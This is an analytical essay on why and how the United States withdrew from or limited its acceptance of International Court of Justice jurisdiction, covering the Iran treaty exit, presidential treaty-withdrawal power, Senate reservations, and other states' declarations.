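The United States gained more by leaving the Treaty of Amity. The first sanctions returned in August 2018 and the treaty ended in October 2019, so Iran can claim under it for only about fourteen months of the sanctions, which have lasted far longer. Anderson recognized that the exit would limit Iran's claims and discourage later suits. He also warned that Iran might file more cases before the one-year notice period ended, but it filed none.

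Withdrawing from the treaty became more valuable to the United States when it attacked Iran in 2025 and again in 2026. Iran took its complaint to the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal, which the two governments had set up in 1981 to end the hostage crisis. Doughty Street Chambers' *Case A-34*, a commentary by London barristers, attributes this choice partly to the end of the treaty. Iran reportedly relies on an American pledge not to intervene in its internal affairs. The tribunal is a poor substitute for the Court because it hears cases between the two governments in order, and one that Iran filed in 1996 under the same pledge is still waiting. In that case, the United States argues that the pledge was only a political commitment.

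Iran might not have won even if the Treaty of Amity had still been in force. Under *Oil Platforms* (2003), it would have had to show that the attacks interrupted trade between the two countries, and sanctions had left little of that trade. But the judges might have ruled on whether the attacks were lawful self-defense, as they did in *Oil Platforms* even though Iran lost. Avoiding such a ruling during a war is an advantage for a government that distrusts the Court. In November 2026 Iran was seeking $290 billion in damages from the United States (CNA, *Iran seeks US$290 billion in damages against the US*, 2026), but it could not use the treaty to bring that claim to the Court.

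### The pending cases and Bolton's review

The Court has still not decided the merits of the sanctions case. Both sides had finished their written arguments by December 2023 (International Court of Justice, 2024), and Doughty Street Chambers listed the case as pending in 2026.

Palestine's case has advanced even less. In November 2018 the Court decided to deal first with its jurisdiction and the claim's admissibility. Palestine filed its memorial, but the Court mentions no American counter-memorial. A hearing was due on 1 June 2021, but that April Palestine asked to postpone it so that the two sides could negotiate. The United States did not object, and the Court put off the hearing until further notice. The case was still on its list in July 2024. The Centre for International Law's *The International Courts & Tribunals Bulletin* (2026), which covers March to May 2026, reports no developments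 in either case. Both were apparently still undecided late that year.

The government published no findings from Bolton's review and has not publicly linked any later withdrawal to it. Bolton left office in September 2019. The review had many treaties to examine, since Justice Stephen Breyer had counted about 70 with similar clauses in 2008.

Anderson had predicted part of the difficulty. Unlike the two Vienna conventions, most treaties with many parties contain the jurisdiction clause in their own text. The United States had usually excluded the clause by a reservation when it joined, as it did with the Genocide Convention. If a court found such a reservation invalid, the government could escape the clause only by leaving or renegotiating the treaty. Anderson therefore expected the review to concentrate on old treaties with single countries, like the one with Iran. Ending such a treaty with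 a friendly country would also end its protection for American companies there. Little of this protection was lost with Iran because sanctions had already cut off most business.

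## Who can give and withdraw American consent

Two-thirds of the senators present consented to the optional protocol on diplomatic relations on 14 September 1965, and President Richard Nixon ratified it on 8 November 1972, according to the proclamation printed with the *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations*. Congress did not vote on the US withdrawal from the protocol, which John Bolton announced at a press briefing in October 2018.

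In practice, one cabinet officer has been able to end American acceptance of a court's jurisdiction, although 34 senators can block acceptance by treaty if all 100 vote. The Senate approved the 1946 declaration by 60 votes to 2, and Secretary of State George Shultz ended it by letter. One of his successors, Condoleezza Rice, withdrew the country from the consular protocol in a letter of two short paragraphs that she alone signed (Rice 2005). Another, Mike Pompeo, announced the end of the treaty with Iran (*Trump Administration Announces Withdrawal from Four International Agreements*, 2019).

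### The president's power to leave a treaty

The Constitution explains how the United States makes treaties but does not mention leaving them. The Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026) traces how the practice changed. In 1798, when war with France seemed near, Congress passed a law declaring that four French treaties no longer bound the country. For most of the 19th century, Congress or the Senate usually took part in ending a treaty. In 1899, President William McKinley's administration ended parts of a commercial treaty with Switzerland on its own authority. A 1909 government memorandum still described joint action as the more "effective and unquestionable" method, but over the 20th century presidents came to act alone routinely.

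Supporters of this practice compare treaties with appointments. The Senate must confirm many senior officials, but the president can generally dismiss them without its consent. Opponents compare treaties with statutes, because the Constitution makes both the supreme law of the land. A president cannot repeal a statute, and so, on this view, cannot cancel a treaty without at least the Senate's consent.

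Neither comparison is exact. Congress can pass a statute over the president's veto, but no treaty takes effect unless the president ratifies it. On the other hand, dismissing an official does not change the law, while ending a treaty may remove rules that American courts apply.

The Supreme Court left the question unsettled in *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979). President Jimmy Carter had given notice ending a defense treaty with Taiwan as part of establishing relations with China, and Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. The Court ordered the lower courts to dismiss the case, but no majority agreed on why. Four justices called it a political question, meaning one for Congress and the president to resolve. Justice Lewis Powell disagreed with them but thought the suit premature because Congress as a body had not opposed Carter.

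Glennon (1987), in *Constitutional Issues in Terminating U.S. Acceptance of Compulsory Jurisdiction*, applied that ruling to Shultz's notice of October 1985 and concluded that a court would probably dismiss any challenge for the same reason. Congress had also shown no intention of opposing the exit, which weakened the constitutional objection itself. He still thought the government should have consulted the Senate before making so large a change.

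Glennon's prediction is convincing for 1985. The text of the declaration also supported the government's position. It allowed the United States to end its acceptance on six months' notice, and the Senate had approved that wording without reserving a role for itself in the decision.

The withdrawals from the two optional protocols are harder to defend because neither protocol has a withdrawal clause. According to the Congressional Research Service, most scholars seem to think that a president may withdraw from a treaty unilaterally if the treaty or international law permits it and Congress has not forbidden it. The president's authority under domestic law to withdraw from the protocols therefore depends partly on whether international law allowed the United States to leave.

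### The NATO statute and the exits of 2026

Until 2020 the executive branch claimed only that a president could withdraw from a treaty without Congress if Congress had not restricted withdrawal. That year President Donald Trump gave notice of withdrawal from the Treaty on Open Skies, an agreement on observation flights over military sites, without waiting out the 120 days' warning that Congress had required. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel went further than the earlier claim, arguing that the requirement was unconstitutional because the power to leave treaties belongs to the president alone. The office's opinions guide the executive branch but do not bind Congress or the courts.

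In 2023, however, Congress barred the president from leaving the North Atlantic Treaty, NATO's founding treaty, unless two-thirds of the senators present consent or Congress passes an act. The statute, in the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* title, also bars spending on an unauthorized exit and requires the president to notify two congressional committees at least 180 days before any withdrawal. It was apparently the first law to prohibit a president from leaving a treaty unilaterally. According to Lawfare, its drafters wanted to put Congress in the strongest possible position to sue.

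A suit over NATO would have a better chance than Goldwater's. Congress has now taken a formal position, which Powell found it had not done in 1979. In *Zivotofsky v. Clinton* (2012), the Supreme Court also held that courts can decide whether a statute intrudes on the president's powers, even in foreign affairs. For these reasons, the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM) sees a substantial possibility that a court would decide such a case on its merits.

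The plaintiffs would still need standing, which means an injury of their own that a court can remedy. Judges have often found that members of Congress lack it. If a court did reach the merits, it would probably use the framework the Supreme Court applied when it rejected President George W. Bush's memorandum in *Medellín v. Texas*. Under that framework, a president who defies a statute wins only if the power belongs to the president alone. In 2015 the Supreme Court upheld a president's refusal to obey a statute on passports because the statute intruded on the president's exclusive power to recognize foreign governments.

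The NATO statute does not protect any agreement on the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. Congress said in the statute that restricting withdrawal from one treaty does not imply that presidents may leave others without Congress, but it did not forbid them to. On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered withdrawal from the UN climate convention and 65 other international bodies and agreements. According to Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*, he claimed authority from "the constitution and laws" of the United States. The Senate had approved the climate convention, but Just Security notes that neither its resolution of consent nor any statute limited withdrawal. The Senate could try to secure a role in any later exit by attaching a condition to its consent, although a president who accepted the 2020 opinion would presumably deny that the condition had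 any force.

The climate exit also revived the question of whether a later president could rejoin a treaty without a new Senate vote. Lawfare's *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?* (2026) treats the question as unresolved. Some scholars think the Senate's original consent is enough, and others think that consent ended with the withdrawal. The diplomatic protocol modestly supports the first view, since Nixon relied on a Senate vote that was already seven years old. If that view is right, a future president could restore American consent to the two protocols as easily as earlier presidents withdrew it. The 1946 declaration is a harder case, because any replacement would probably have new terms that the Senate had not approved.

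### Leaving an agreement that has no exit clause

International law has its own test for withdrawal, whatever the Constitution allows. Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how treaties work, covers treaties that do not mention withdrawal. A party to such a treaty may not leave unless:

- the parties intended to allow withdrawal; or
- the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw.

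A party that may leave a treaty must still give at least twelve months' notice. The United States never joined the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which contains this rule, but it regards most of the convention's rules as customary law, which binds countries even if they haven't joined a treaty.

The American notices do not fit this rule well. Rice wrote that the United States "hereby withdraws". The 2018 notice repeated her wording exactly, as the international lawyer Chimène Keitner pointed out, and neither letter mentioned a waiting period. In a 2007 statement, the State Department simply said it had exercised its right to leave the consular protocol. The department had taken a stricter view in 1971, when, according to Quigley, Secretary of State William Rogers told the Senate that a country withdrawing from a treaty had to inform the other parties and give them a chance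 to object.

Quigley doubts that the United States could leave the consular protocol. No delegate at the 1963 conference mentioned withdrawal, and the United States had argued that compulsory settlement of disputes was central to the project. Lawyers usually infer a right to leave treaties that depend on close relations, such as alliances and commercial treaties, or the founding treaties of international organizations, but the protocol is open to governments with no special ties. Quigley also cites a 1997 judgment in which the Court refused to infer such a right for Hungary, which had tried to leave a treaty with Czechoslovakia on joint works on the Danube.

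The British treaty lawyer Anthony Aust took the opposite view, arguing that countries can usually leave agreements on settling disputes because international courts depend on consent. Quigley replied that every treaty depends on consent, so the argument would allow countries to leave any treaty and make Article 56 pointless. Aust also wrote that countries had left similar protocols without legal objection, but his only example was the American withdrawal in 2005.

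Quigley answers Aust's general argument, but the 1984 Nicaragua judgment offers better support for a right to leave. The judges thought a country could end even an open-ended declaration if it gave reasonable notice, which also counts against the American claim to be able to leave at once. Anderson likewise thought it more likely that the 2018 withdrawal required a year's notice than that it was impossible.

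On that reading, the United States could still be sued under the consular protocol until March 2006 and under the diplomatic protocol until October 2019. No government sued it under either protocol in those periods, so the Court has never had to decide whether that reading is correct.

Storey goes further than Quigley, arguing that a country must leave the whole consular convention to escape the Court's jurisdiction. Because the convention gives rights to individuals, Storey thinks a country should not be able to keep the convention while removing the remedy. The concern is reasonable, but the rule would give a government that disliked the Court a reason to abandon consular rights altogether. Governments also created the separate protocol so that countries could join the convention without accepting the Court's jurisdiction.

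Storey also cites a UN human rights office statement, made after Texas executed José Medellín, that the United States had to comply with the Court's decisions. This is weak evidence that the withdrawal was invalid, because the duty to obey the Avena judgment came from the UN Charter and would have remained even after a valid withdrawal.

Official records do not settle the matter. The UN Secretary-General, who keeps the list of parties, circulated Rice's letter and posted it as a "communication notifying its withdrawal". He had been less neutral in 1997, when he told North Korea that it could not leave the main UN treaty on civil and political rights unless every other party agreed. In October 2018 Anderson found that the UN treaty office still listed the United States as a party to the consular protocol but also noted the 2005 letter.

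In the Dutch government's Treaty Database, the entry for the *Optional Protocol concerning the Compulsory Settlement of Disputes* gives 7 March 2005 as the date of both the American notice of withdrawal and the end of American membership. The entry for the *Optional Protocol to the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations* reproduces the notice of 12 October 2018 but gives no date on which membership ended. Neither entry establishes whether the withdrawal was valid, which the Court would decide under Article 36(6) of its Statute if another party sued the United States under that protocol.

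The consular withdrawal affected American case law almost at once. In 2006 the Supreme Court cited it as a further reason not to follow the International Court's reading of the consular convention. The justices doubted that they should give decisive weight to a tribunal whose jurisdiction the country no longer recognized. Quigley objects that the United States had been a party to the cases that produced that reading. Even so, a letter from the secretary of state had helped to weaken arguments based on the convention, which remained in force.

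### How the Senate limits consent in advance

The Senate has had little say over withdrawals, but it can limit what the United States accepts when it joins a treaty. The Senate attaches a reservation to its resolution of consent, and the president includes that reservation when ratifying the treaty. The American reservation to the Genocide Convention of 1948 became the model for later ones. Article IX of the convention lets any party to a dispute about the convention go to the Court. Under the reservation, the United States must give its specific consent in each case before anyone can submit a dispute to which it is a party.

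The Senate approved the convention with this condition in February 1986, four months after Shultz's notice and two months before the notice took effect. The United States ratified the convention in November 1988 and later limited its consent under two other human rights conventions.

| Convention | American ratification | American reservation on the Court | What the convention allows |
|---|---|---|---|
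| Genocide | November 1988 | Article IX: specific consent in each case | No rule on reservations |
| Racial discrimination | October 1994 | Article 22: specific consent in each case | No reservation that conflicts with its purpose; one does if two-thirds of the parties object |
| Torture | October 1994 | Article 30: not bound, but may agree in a particular case | Parties may opt out of the Court's jurisdiction |

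A specific-consent reservation avoids the arguments over good faith that surrounded the Connally Reservation, because the Court only has to check whether the United States has agreed to the case. A treaty clause that would otherwise give consent in advance therefore leaves the parties with little more than the option of making a special agreement later.

Because of reciprocity, a party that the United States accused of genocide could also rely on the American condition.

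### Yugoslavia v. United States

A 1999 case tested the genocide reservation. NATO began bombing Yugoslavia on 24 March over its treatment of Albanians in Kosovo. On 29 April Yugoslavia sued ten NATO members, including the United States, accusing them of using force illegally and of breaching the Genocide Convention. It asked the Court to order an immediate halt to the bombing.

Yugoslavia could base jurisdiction over the United States only on Article IX of the Genocide Convention or on the rule that lets a government consent after another has sued it. The United States refused to consent, and its lawyers relied on the American reservation to Article IX. Yugoslavia disputed their reading of the convention but offered no argument against the reservation.

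In its ruling on 2 June, the Court noted that the convention does not prohibit reservations and that Yugoslavia had never objected to this one. The United States had not given the consent that the reservation required, so the Court "manifestly" lacked jurisdiction. It refused the request for an order and removed the case from its list, 34 days after Yugoslavia filed. The case against Spain, which had excluded Article IX entirely, ended the same day.

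The other eight countries also avoided an order to stop bombing, but their cases continued until December 2004, when the Court dismissed them because Yugoslavia had not been a party to its Statute at the time it sued. The reservation therefore saved the United States more than five years of litigation over a military campaign, without a ruling on self-defense or a dispute about the timing of a withdrawal. The Vandenberg reservation had protected the United States much less in the Nicaragua case.

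### Do these reservations defeat a treaty's purpose?

In a 1951 advisory opinion on the Genocide Convention, the Court held that a country can make a reservation and still be a party if the reservation is compatible with the convention's object and purpose. Critics argue that excluding Article IX fails this test. Governments commit or tolerate most genocides, so victims can rarely expect justice from the courts of the country responsible. If that country can also block suits by other governments, there may be no judicial remedy when it breaks its promise.

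In December 1989 the Netherlands declared that reservations to Article IX were incompatible with the convention's purpose and that it did not consider the United States a party. Britain also refused to accept the American reservation but did not draw the same conclusion.

The Court rejected the criticism in 2006, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo's case against Rwanda. Rwanda had excluded Article IX of the Genocide Convention, and the Court held that this affected only its own jurisdiction, not Rwanda's duty to prevent and punish genocide. It also upheld Rwanda's similar reservation to the racial discrimination convention, because too few parties had objected. Five judges agreed with the result but wrote separately that a reservation to Article IX might conflict with the Genocide Convention's purpose and that the Court should revisit the issue.

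The majority was right to distinguish a duty from the means of enforcing it, since most international duties are binding even though no court can enforce them. But the five judges' objection has some merit for this convention, because its parties depend heavily on one another to respond to breaches. The objection is weaker for the convention on racial discrimination, which has its own test for reservations, and it fails for the convention on torture, which expressly allows parties to opt out.

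Anderson raised the risk in 2018 that a court might find the American reservation to the Genocide Convention invalid, though the 2006 ruling makes this unlikely for now. If a court did so, it would face the same problem as with the Connally Reservation. It could strike out the reservation and hold the United States to Article IX, which the Senate never agreed to, or follow the Dutch view and treat the United States as outside the convention.

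### Treaties that still allow suits against the United States

Many older agreements contain jurisdiction clauses that the United States accepted without a reservation.

| Kind of treaty | Examples | Route to the Court |
|---|---|---|
| Friendship and commerce | Italy, 1948 (Article XXVI); Japan, 1953 (Article XXIV); West Germany, 1954 (Article XXVII) | Suit if diplomacy fails |
| Crimes against aircraft | Hague Convention, 1970 (Article 12); Montreal Convention, 1971 (Article 14) | Suit if the parties cannot organize an arbitration within six months |
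| Civil aviation | Chicago Convention, 1944 (Article 84) | Appeal from a decision of the International Civil Aviation Organization's council |
| Refugees | Refugee Protocol, 1967 (Article IV) | Suit if other means of settlement fail |
| UN privileges | Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations, 1946 (Section 30) | Suit between states; binding advisory opinion in a dispute with the UN |

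The commercial treaties are probably the broadest of these, because their clauses closely resemble the one Iran used to challenge naval attacks and sanctions. They are mostly with friendly countries, which have had little reason to sue. The United States can also sue under them, as it did under the Italian treaty in 1987. If relations with one of these countries broke down, the government could generally end the treaty on a year's notice, as it did with Iran.

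The aviation conventions have many more parties, including states hostile to the United States. Libya used the Montreal Convention to sue the United States in March 1992, after Washington demanded that it hand over two men suspected of bombing an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. Libya argued that the convention entitled it to prosecute the suspects itself. The Court rejected the American objection to its jurisdiction in February 1998, and the case stayed open until the two governments ended it by agreement in September 2003.

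The United States did not opt out of the Court's jurisdiction when it joined the Montreal Convention, although the convention allowed it to. When it joined the newer conventions on terrorist bombings and terrorist financing in 2002, it opted out but kept the right to accept the Court's jurisdiction in a particular case.

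## How other states behave and which cases the United States still accepts

Most countries, like the United States today, have no declaration under the optional clause. Penny counted 74 declarations, and Iceland added another on 26 February 2026. That brought the total to 75 by the Centre for International Law's count, or 39 percent of the UN's 193 members. In 1985, when Washington gave notice, 29 percent of the states entitled to join had declarations.

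The system has therefore grown without the United States, but very little in recent years. In the decade before Iceland's declaration, only two countries that had no declaration made one, Iran and Equatorial Guinea, and both accepted only disputes about the immunity of states, their officials or their property. Iceland accepted much more, and its declaration, published in the United Nations' *Iceland* (2026), limits the Court's power only over the law of the sea. The Western group is the only regional group at the UN in which most countries have declarations. Five countries, including the Philippines, still have a self-judging clause like the Connally Reservation.

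### The other permanent members

Britain is the only permanent member of the Security Council with a declaration. Russia has never made one. In 1972 the People's Republic of China refused to recognize a declaration that the previous Chinese government had made in 1946.

France withdrew from compulsory jurisdiction in circumstances much like the American ones. Australia and New Zealand sued it in 1973 over its nuclear tests in the Pacific, and that June the Court issued interim orders telling France to avoid tests that dropped fallout on their territory. France's declaration already excluded disputes about national defense, but the Court can issue an interim order after only a preliminary look at its jurisdiction. France ended its declaration in 1974. According to Penny, it did so rather than add stricter reservations partly because even a heavily restricted declaration can lead to interim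 orders. The French experience lends some support to Abraham Sofaer's 1985 warning that careful drafting could not protect the United States.

### Six months' warning and an immediate exit

Britain kept its declaration but changed it in February 2017, a few months after the Court dismissed a suit by the Marshall Islands over nuclear disarmament. The new text, which appears in the Centre for International Law's *Declarations Recognizing as Compulsory the Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice* (2024), excludes disputes about nuclear weapons unless the other nuclear powers in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (the United States, Russia, France and China) have also consented and are parties to the case. The clause resembles the Vandenberg reservation of 1946 but plainly identifies the states that must take part. None of the four has a declaration, so the condition is almost impossible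 to meet.

Britain also began to require six months' written notice of any suit. Canada copied this requirement almost word for word on 28 August 2023. Two months earlier, Iran had deposited its own declaration and, the next day, sued Canada over a law that removes state immunity in terrorism cases.

The British and Canadian governments both defended their warning periods as invitations to negotiate, but both countries can also change or end their declarations with immediate effect. A government that wants to sue Canada must describe the dispute in a letter, say that it intends to go to the Court, and then wait six months. At any time in those months, Canada can exclude that dispute, or that government, from its declaration. If it does, Canada's consent no longer covers the case when the claimant files, and the Court must decline it. Penny therefore calls the Canadian acceptance compulsory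 in name only.

If the American declaration had contained these two terms in 1984, Nicaragua would have had to give six months' notice of its suit, and George Shultz's letter would have defeated the claim under the optional clause.

| State | Added the warning | Earlier suit against it | Can it leave during the warning period? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | February 2017 | Marshall Islands, over nuclear disarmament | Yes |
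| Latvia | September 2019 | None | Yes |
| Canada | August 2023 | Iran, over state immunity | Yes |
| Poland | July 2024 | None | No, changes take six months |
| Germany | October 2025 | Nicaragua, over support for Israel | Yes |

Reciprocity makes the arrangement a disadvantage for Canada as a claimant, more so against some opponents than others. Canada would probably have to give six months' warning too, because the requirement limits which disputes it accepts. An opponent that can leave at once could do so during those six months and escape the case. An opponent like Poland, whose changes take six months to take effect, could not easily escape, because the Court ruled in the Nicaragua case that reciprocity does not extend to the terms for leaving. If Canada gave Poland warning on 1 March and Poland narrowed its declaration on 15 March, Canada could file on 1 September, two weeks before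 the change took effect.

Sources differ on how far back Canada's acceptance goes. Penny gives a starting date of May 1994, but under the unofficial text from the Centre for International Law, the acceptance covers only disputes that arise after the 2023 declaration.

No court has ruled on whether the combination is valid. Robert Kolb, a scholar of the Court whom Penny cites, argues that a state should not be able to manipulate its promise in this way. The Court would probably still uphold the combination, because it said in 2016 that a state is "free to provide that that declaration may be withdrawn with immediate effect". The judges can also check dates and letters, so they keep their power under Article 36(6) to decide on their own jurisdiction. Under the Connally Reservation, a government could decide after a suit had begun that the case was excluded and tell the judges to accept that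 decision. Under the new clauses, a government has nearly the same control but must act earlier and in public.

Penny thinks Canada would do better to withdraw its declaration altogether, because each use of the escape would show that the government doubted its own case. Canada has never sued another state under the optional clause, so it would lose little.

Germany's change to its declaration in October 2025 shows how quickly the practice is spreading. On 2 February 2024 Nicaragua sent Germany a diplomatic note demanding that it stop supplying arms to Israel, and on 1 March Nicaragua sued. Germany's declaration at the time excluded suits by states that had accepted the Court's compulsory jurisdiction less than twelve months earlier, but this did not cover Nicaragua, whose current declaration dated from 2001. Marquardt (2026), in *Necessitated Negotiations*, attributes Germany's change to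 this case. In its notice to parliament, *Änderung der Erklärung über die Anerkennung der obligatorischen Zuständigkeit des Internationalen Gerichtshofs* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2025), the government referred more generally to the experience of recent years and said it wanted a dialogue before any litigation.

The change does not affect Nicaragua's pending case. Germany asked the Court on 7 September 2026 to dismiss that case, as van den Berg reported for Reuters. The change would also not stop a similar suit in future if the claimant relied only on the Genocide Convention, because that treaty's jurisdiction clause requires no warning.

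### The cases the United States brought and faced

The International Court of Justice's *Contentious cases organized by State* has 25 entries for the United States. Sorting them by date shows how the country's position changed.

| Period | United States sued | Others sued the United States | Both sides agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 to 1985 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| 1986 to May 2025 | 1 | 11 | 0 |

Only two of the nine American suits reached a judgment. Six of the others failed because the Soviet Union and its allies had not consented to the Court's jurisdiction, and the United States dropped the seventh, against Bulgaria, because of its own self-judging clause. The United States was mostly a claimant in the first forty years, though it gained very little from its suits, and since 1986 it has almost always been the defendant.

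The only case the United States submitted by special agreement was its dispute with Canada over the maritime boundary in the Gulf of Maine, where both countries fished and hoped to find oil. A five-judge chamber drew the boundary on 12 October 1984. That same week, American lawyers were arguing before the full Court that it had no power to hear Nicaragua's case against the United States.

The other late case, *Elettronica Sicula* or ELSI, was about a factory in Palermo that belonged to the American companies Raytheon and Machlett. They were closing it in 1968 when the mayor seized it. The United States sued Italy in 1987 under a 1948 commercial treaty, arguing that the seizure had wrecked the companies' plan for an orderly sale of the assets. Italy agreed to have a chamber of the Court hear the case, and in July 1989 the chamber rejected the American claim by four votes to one.

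### How a chamber gives the parties a say over the judges

Under Article 26 of its Statute, the Court can form a chamber for a single case. The two governments must approve the number of judges. The Court's president then asks for their views on who should sit, and the full Court elects the members by secret ballot. A chamber's judgment counts as a judgment of the Court.

Formally, the parties can only express a preference about which judges sit in a chamber, but they have real influence because they can take the dispute elsewhere, as Canada and the United States could under their 1979 treaty. The chamber that heard their Gulf of Maine case had one judge each from Italy, France, West Germany and the United States, and a fifth whom Canada appointed for the case.

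This influence depends on both sides wanting the case to go ahead. A government sued against its will can ask for a chamber, but the claimant can insist on the full court. Nicaragua, for example, would have had no reason to exchange the full court of fifteen judges for a chamber that suited the United States.

Choosing judges does not guarantee a win either. In the Nicaragua case, four of the five members of the ELSI chamber (Shigeru Oda, Roberto Ago, Stephen Schwebel and Robert Jennings) had opposed jurisdiction under the optional clause, and the fifth, José María Ruda, had voted against jurisdiction under the friendship treaty. The United States could hardly have hoped for a more sympathetic panel, but only Schwebel voted for it. Although it lost, the United States did not end its treaty with Italy.

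### The talks with Moscow in 1988

The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev proposed that all five permanent members of the Security Council accept the Court's compulsory jurisdiction. In the summer of 1988, the United States responded with a much narrower offer, under which the two countries would draw up a list of treaties and agree in advance to obey the Court's rulings on them. According to the Los Angeles Times, some covered technical subjects such as patents, and others diplomatic privileges. The United States had already joined most of them, while the Soviet Union had entered reservations.

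The offer would therefore have required little of Washington. By Sofaer's count, reported in the Los Angeles Times editorial *Support for World Court*, the United States was already party to about 60 treaties that sent disputes to the Court. It also wanted to use five-judge chambers and insisted that the use of force and national security stay outside the Court's jurisdiction. The editorial described the response as limited, if not timid, but still a step in the right direction.

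In March 1989 the Soviet Union dropped its reservations to the Court's jurisdiction under six human rights treaties, including the Genocide Convention. The United States had joined that convention four months earlier with a reservation requiring its consent to each case. This left the Soviet Union more open to suit over genocide than the United States, and Ukraine used the convention to sue Russia in 2022.

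### Intervening for Israel in 2026

South Africa sued Israel in December 2023, accusing it of genocide in Gaza. On 12 March 2026 the United States filed a declaration of intervention under Article 63 of the Statute, which lets any party to a treaty give its views when the treaty's meaning is at issue. Namibia, Hungary and Fiji filed the same day. In its filing, the United States stated "in the strongest terms possible" that the allegations are false, according to TRT World's *US intervenes to support Israel in Gaza genocide case at UN court* (2026).

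That sentence goes further than Article 63 allows. An intervening state may argue about what the convention means, but proving the facts is up to South Africa and Israel. The intervening state must also accept the Court's reading of the treaty, as Karsu explains in *Four States File Declarations of Intervention in South Africa v. Israel*. This carries little risk for the United States. If the judges adopt a broad definition of genocide, it will bind the United States, but because of the US reservation, nobody could use that definition to sue the country without its consent.

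The United States had also intervened in Ukraine's case against Russia, as the House Foreign Affairs Committee recalled in its *Letter to President Biden Secretary Blinken Regarding ICJ Intervention* (2024). In June 2023 the Court excluded it from the jurisdiction stage because of its reservation. That stage concerned Article IX of the Genocide Convention, and the judges reasoned that a state that had not accepted the article had no standing to argue about its meaning. The ruling should matter less in the Gaza case if the argument is about the definition of genocide.

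By 30 October 2026 the Court had not ruled on any of the interventions in the Gaza case, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *The Hague Group and the Uneven Volatility of Intervention Coalitions* (2026). Colombia had withdrawn its intervention on 18 September after a change of government, with almost no legal consequences. The United States could also withdraw its filing. The filing shows that a government that calls the Court politicized may still want to influence its rulings, but it does not expose the United States to new suits.

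### Are the judges biased?

American officials have complained about the judges since before the Court opened. In *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?*, Posner and de Figueiredo (2005) tested this complaint statistically, examining whether judges in cases from 1946 to 2004 tended to vote for countries that resembled their own.

| A judge favors a state that | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|
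| Appointed the judge | Strong |
| Is about as rich as the judge's own | Strong |
| Has a similar political system | Weaker |
| Shares its language or religion | Weaker still |
| Belongs to the same region or military alliance | Weak or none |

Judges also tended to favor their own countries in cases from 2005 to 2016, and they tended to favor countries that share their main language.

The first finding, that judges tend to favor their own country, is the least worrying for a defendant. A government with no judge of its nationality on the bench can appoint one for the case, so each side normally has one judge inclined to favor it, and their votes cancel out. Judges also sometimes vote against their own country, as the American judge Thomas Buergenthal did when he joined the majority against the United States in the 2004 Avena case.

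The finding about wealth matters more to the United States, because it is richer than nearly every country that might sue it and many of the judges come from poorer countries. Wealth might also help explain the 1984 vote on Nicaragua. The five judges who rejected jurisdiction under the optional clause came from the United States and four of its allies, but all five countries were also rich. The State Department blamed Cold War loyalties, but Posner and de Figueiredo found little or no general evidence of such loyalties.

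Neither pattern proves that a particular judgment was wrong. The study covers only dozens of cases, and governments choose which cases to bring. If poor countries sued rich ones mainly when they had strong claims, even impartial judges would often vote for the poor country. To distinguish bias from merit, a statistician would need an independent measure of which side deserved to win, which no one has.

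### Does independence make a court less effective?

Posner and Yoo (2005) argued in *Judicial Independence in International Tribunals* that international tribunals work well only when governments closely control the judges, for example by setting up a panel for one dispute and deciding whether to reappoint its members. On this view, independent judges on a permanent court will pursue their own ideas of justice, and governments will ignore the court or leave it. This argument about tribunals in general supports the American preference for chambers.

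Helfer and Slaughter, in *Why States Create International Tribunals*, replied that the argument rested on errors of method and fact. They pointed out that governments had kept creating independent courts and submitting to them, which would be strange if the courts did not serve those governments' interests.

The American record is consistent with Posner and Yoo's argument, but the cases differed in more than their judges. The United States carried out the judgment of the Gulf of Maine chamber, rejected the full Court's judgment for Nicaragua, and only partly carried out the one for Mexico. Canada and the United States both wanted a boundary, and almost any line was better than none. Nicaragua wanted to stop a war that Washington wanted to continue, and Washington would probably have rejected a ruling for Nicaragua from a hand-picked panel too. Separating the effect of the judges from that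 of the dispute would require comparing similar disputes before different kinds of tribunal, and such disputes are hard to find.

Penny is more optimistic about permanent courts. He writes that losing states often comply substantially with the Court's final judgments, even when they did not bring the case, but he acknowledges that research on compliance is limited.

### Why did the United States leave?

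Defeat at the Court could explain the American exits of 1985 and 2005, but not those of 2018, when the government left two agreements before losing on the merits in either suit. The United States has also often stayed after losing. It kept the Treaty of Amity for 22 years after the Court accepted jurisdiction over the attacks on Iranian oil platforms. It stayed in the consular protocol after losing to Germany in 2001, and in the Montreal Convention after losing to Libya on jurisdiction in 1998. Other countries have also acted without first losing a case. Britain restricted its declaration after winning, and Canada and Germany restricted theirs while the suits against them were still pending.

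Great-power status explains less than it seems to about why states don't accept compulsory jurisdiction. Four of the five permanent members of the Security Council have no declaration accepting it, but neither do 114 other countries, most of them weak. If the permanent members accepted it at the same rate as other countries, about two of the five would have declarations instead of one, and that difference is too small to show anything. The United States was also a great power throughout the forty years it accepted general jurisdiction. Its status does help explain how it could ignore the Nicaragua judgment, because it came with a Security Council veto.

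The Senate shaped what the United States accepted and has made a return difficult, but it did not vote for any of the withdrawals. Canada's cabinet can narrow, end or restore the country's declaration without a vote in parliament, so a later government could easily reverse the 2023 change. An American president can withdraw without a Senate vote but would probably need the support of two-thirds of the Senate to make a new general declaration. Senate politics therefore better explains why the 1985 withdrawal has lasted than why it happened.

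American officials plainly distrusted the Court's judges, which explains their interest in chambers, the smaller panels that the United States could help choose. But distrust does not seem to be the main reason the United States limits the cases it accepts. In 1988 it wanted cases heard by such panels, yet it refused to let even them rule on force or national security. It has also kept defending itself against Iran before the full Court.

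The subject of the suit and how hard the judgment is to obey are better guides to whether a state will withdraw or change its terms. France withdrew its consent to the court's jurisdiction after a suit about nuclear tests. Britain changed its terms after a suit about nuclear weapons, and Germany did so after a suit about arms for Israel. The United States withdrew its consent after suits about a covert war, death sentences and sanctions. In the consular cases, the government could answer the 2001 judgment with letters to state officials, but the 2004 judgment required courts to review 51 convictions, and the United States withdrew within a year.

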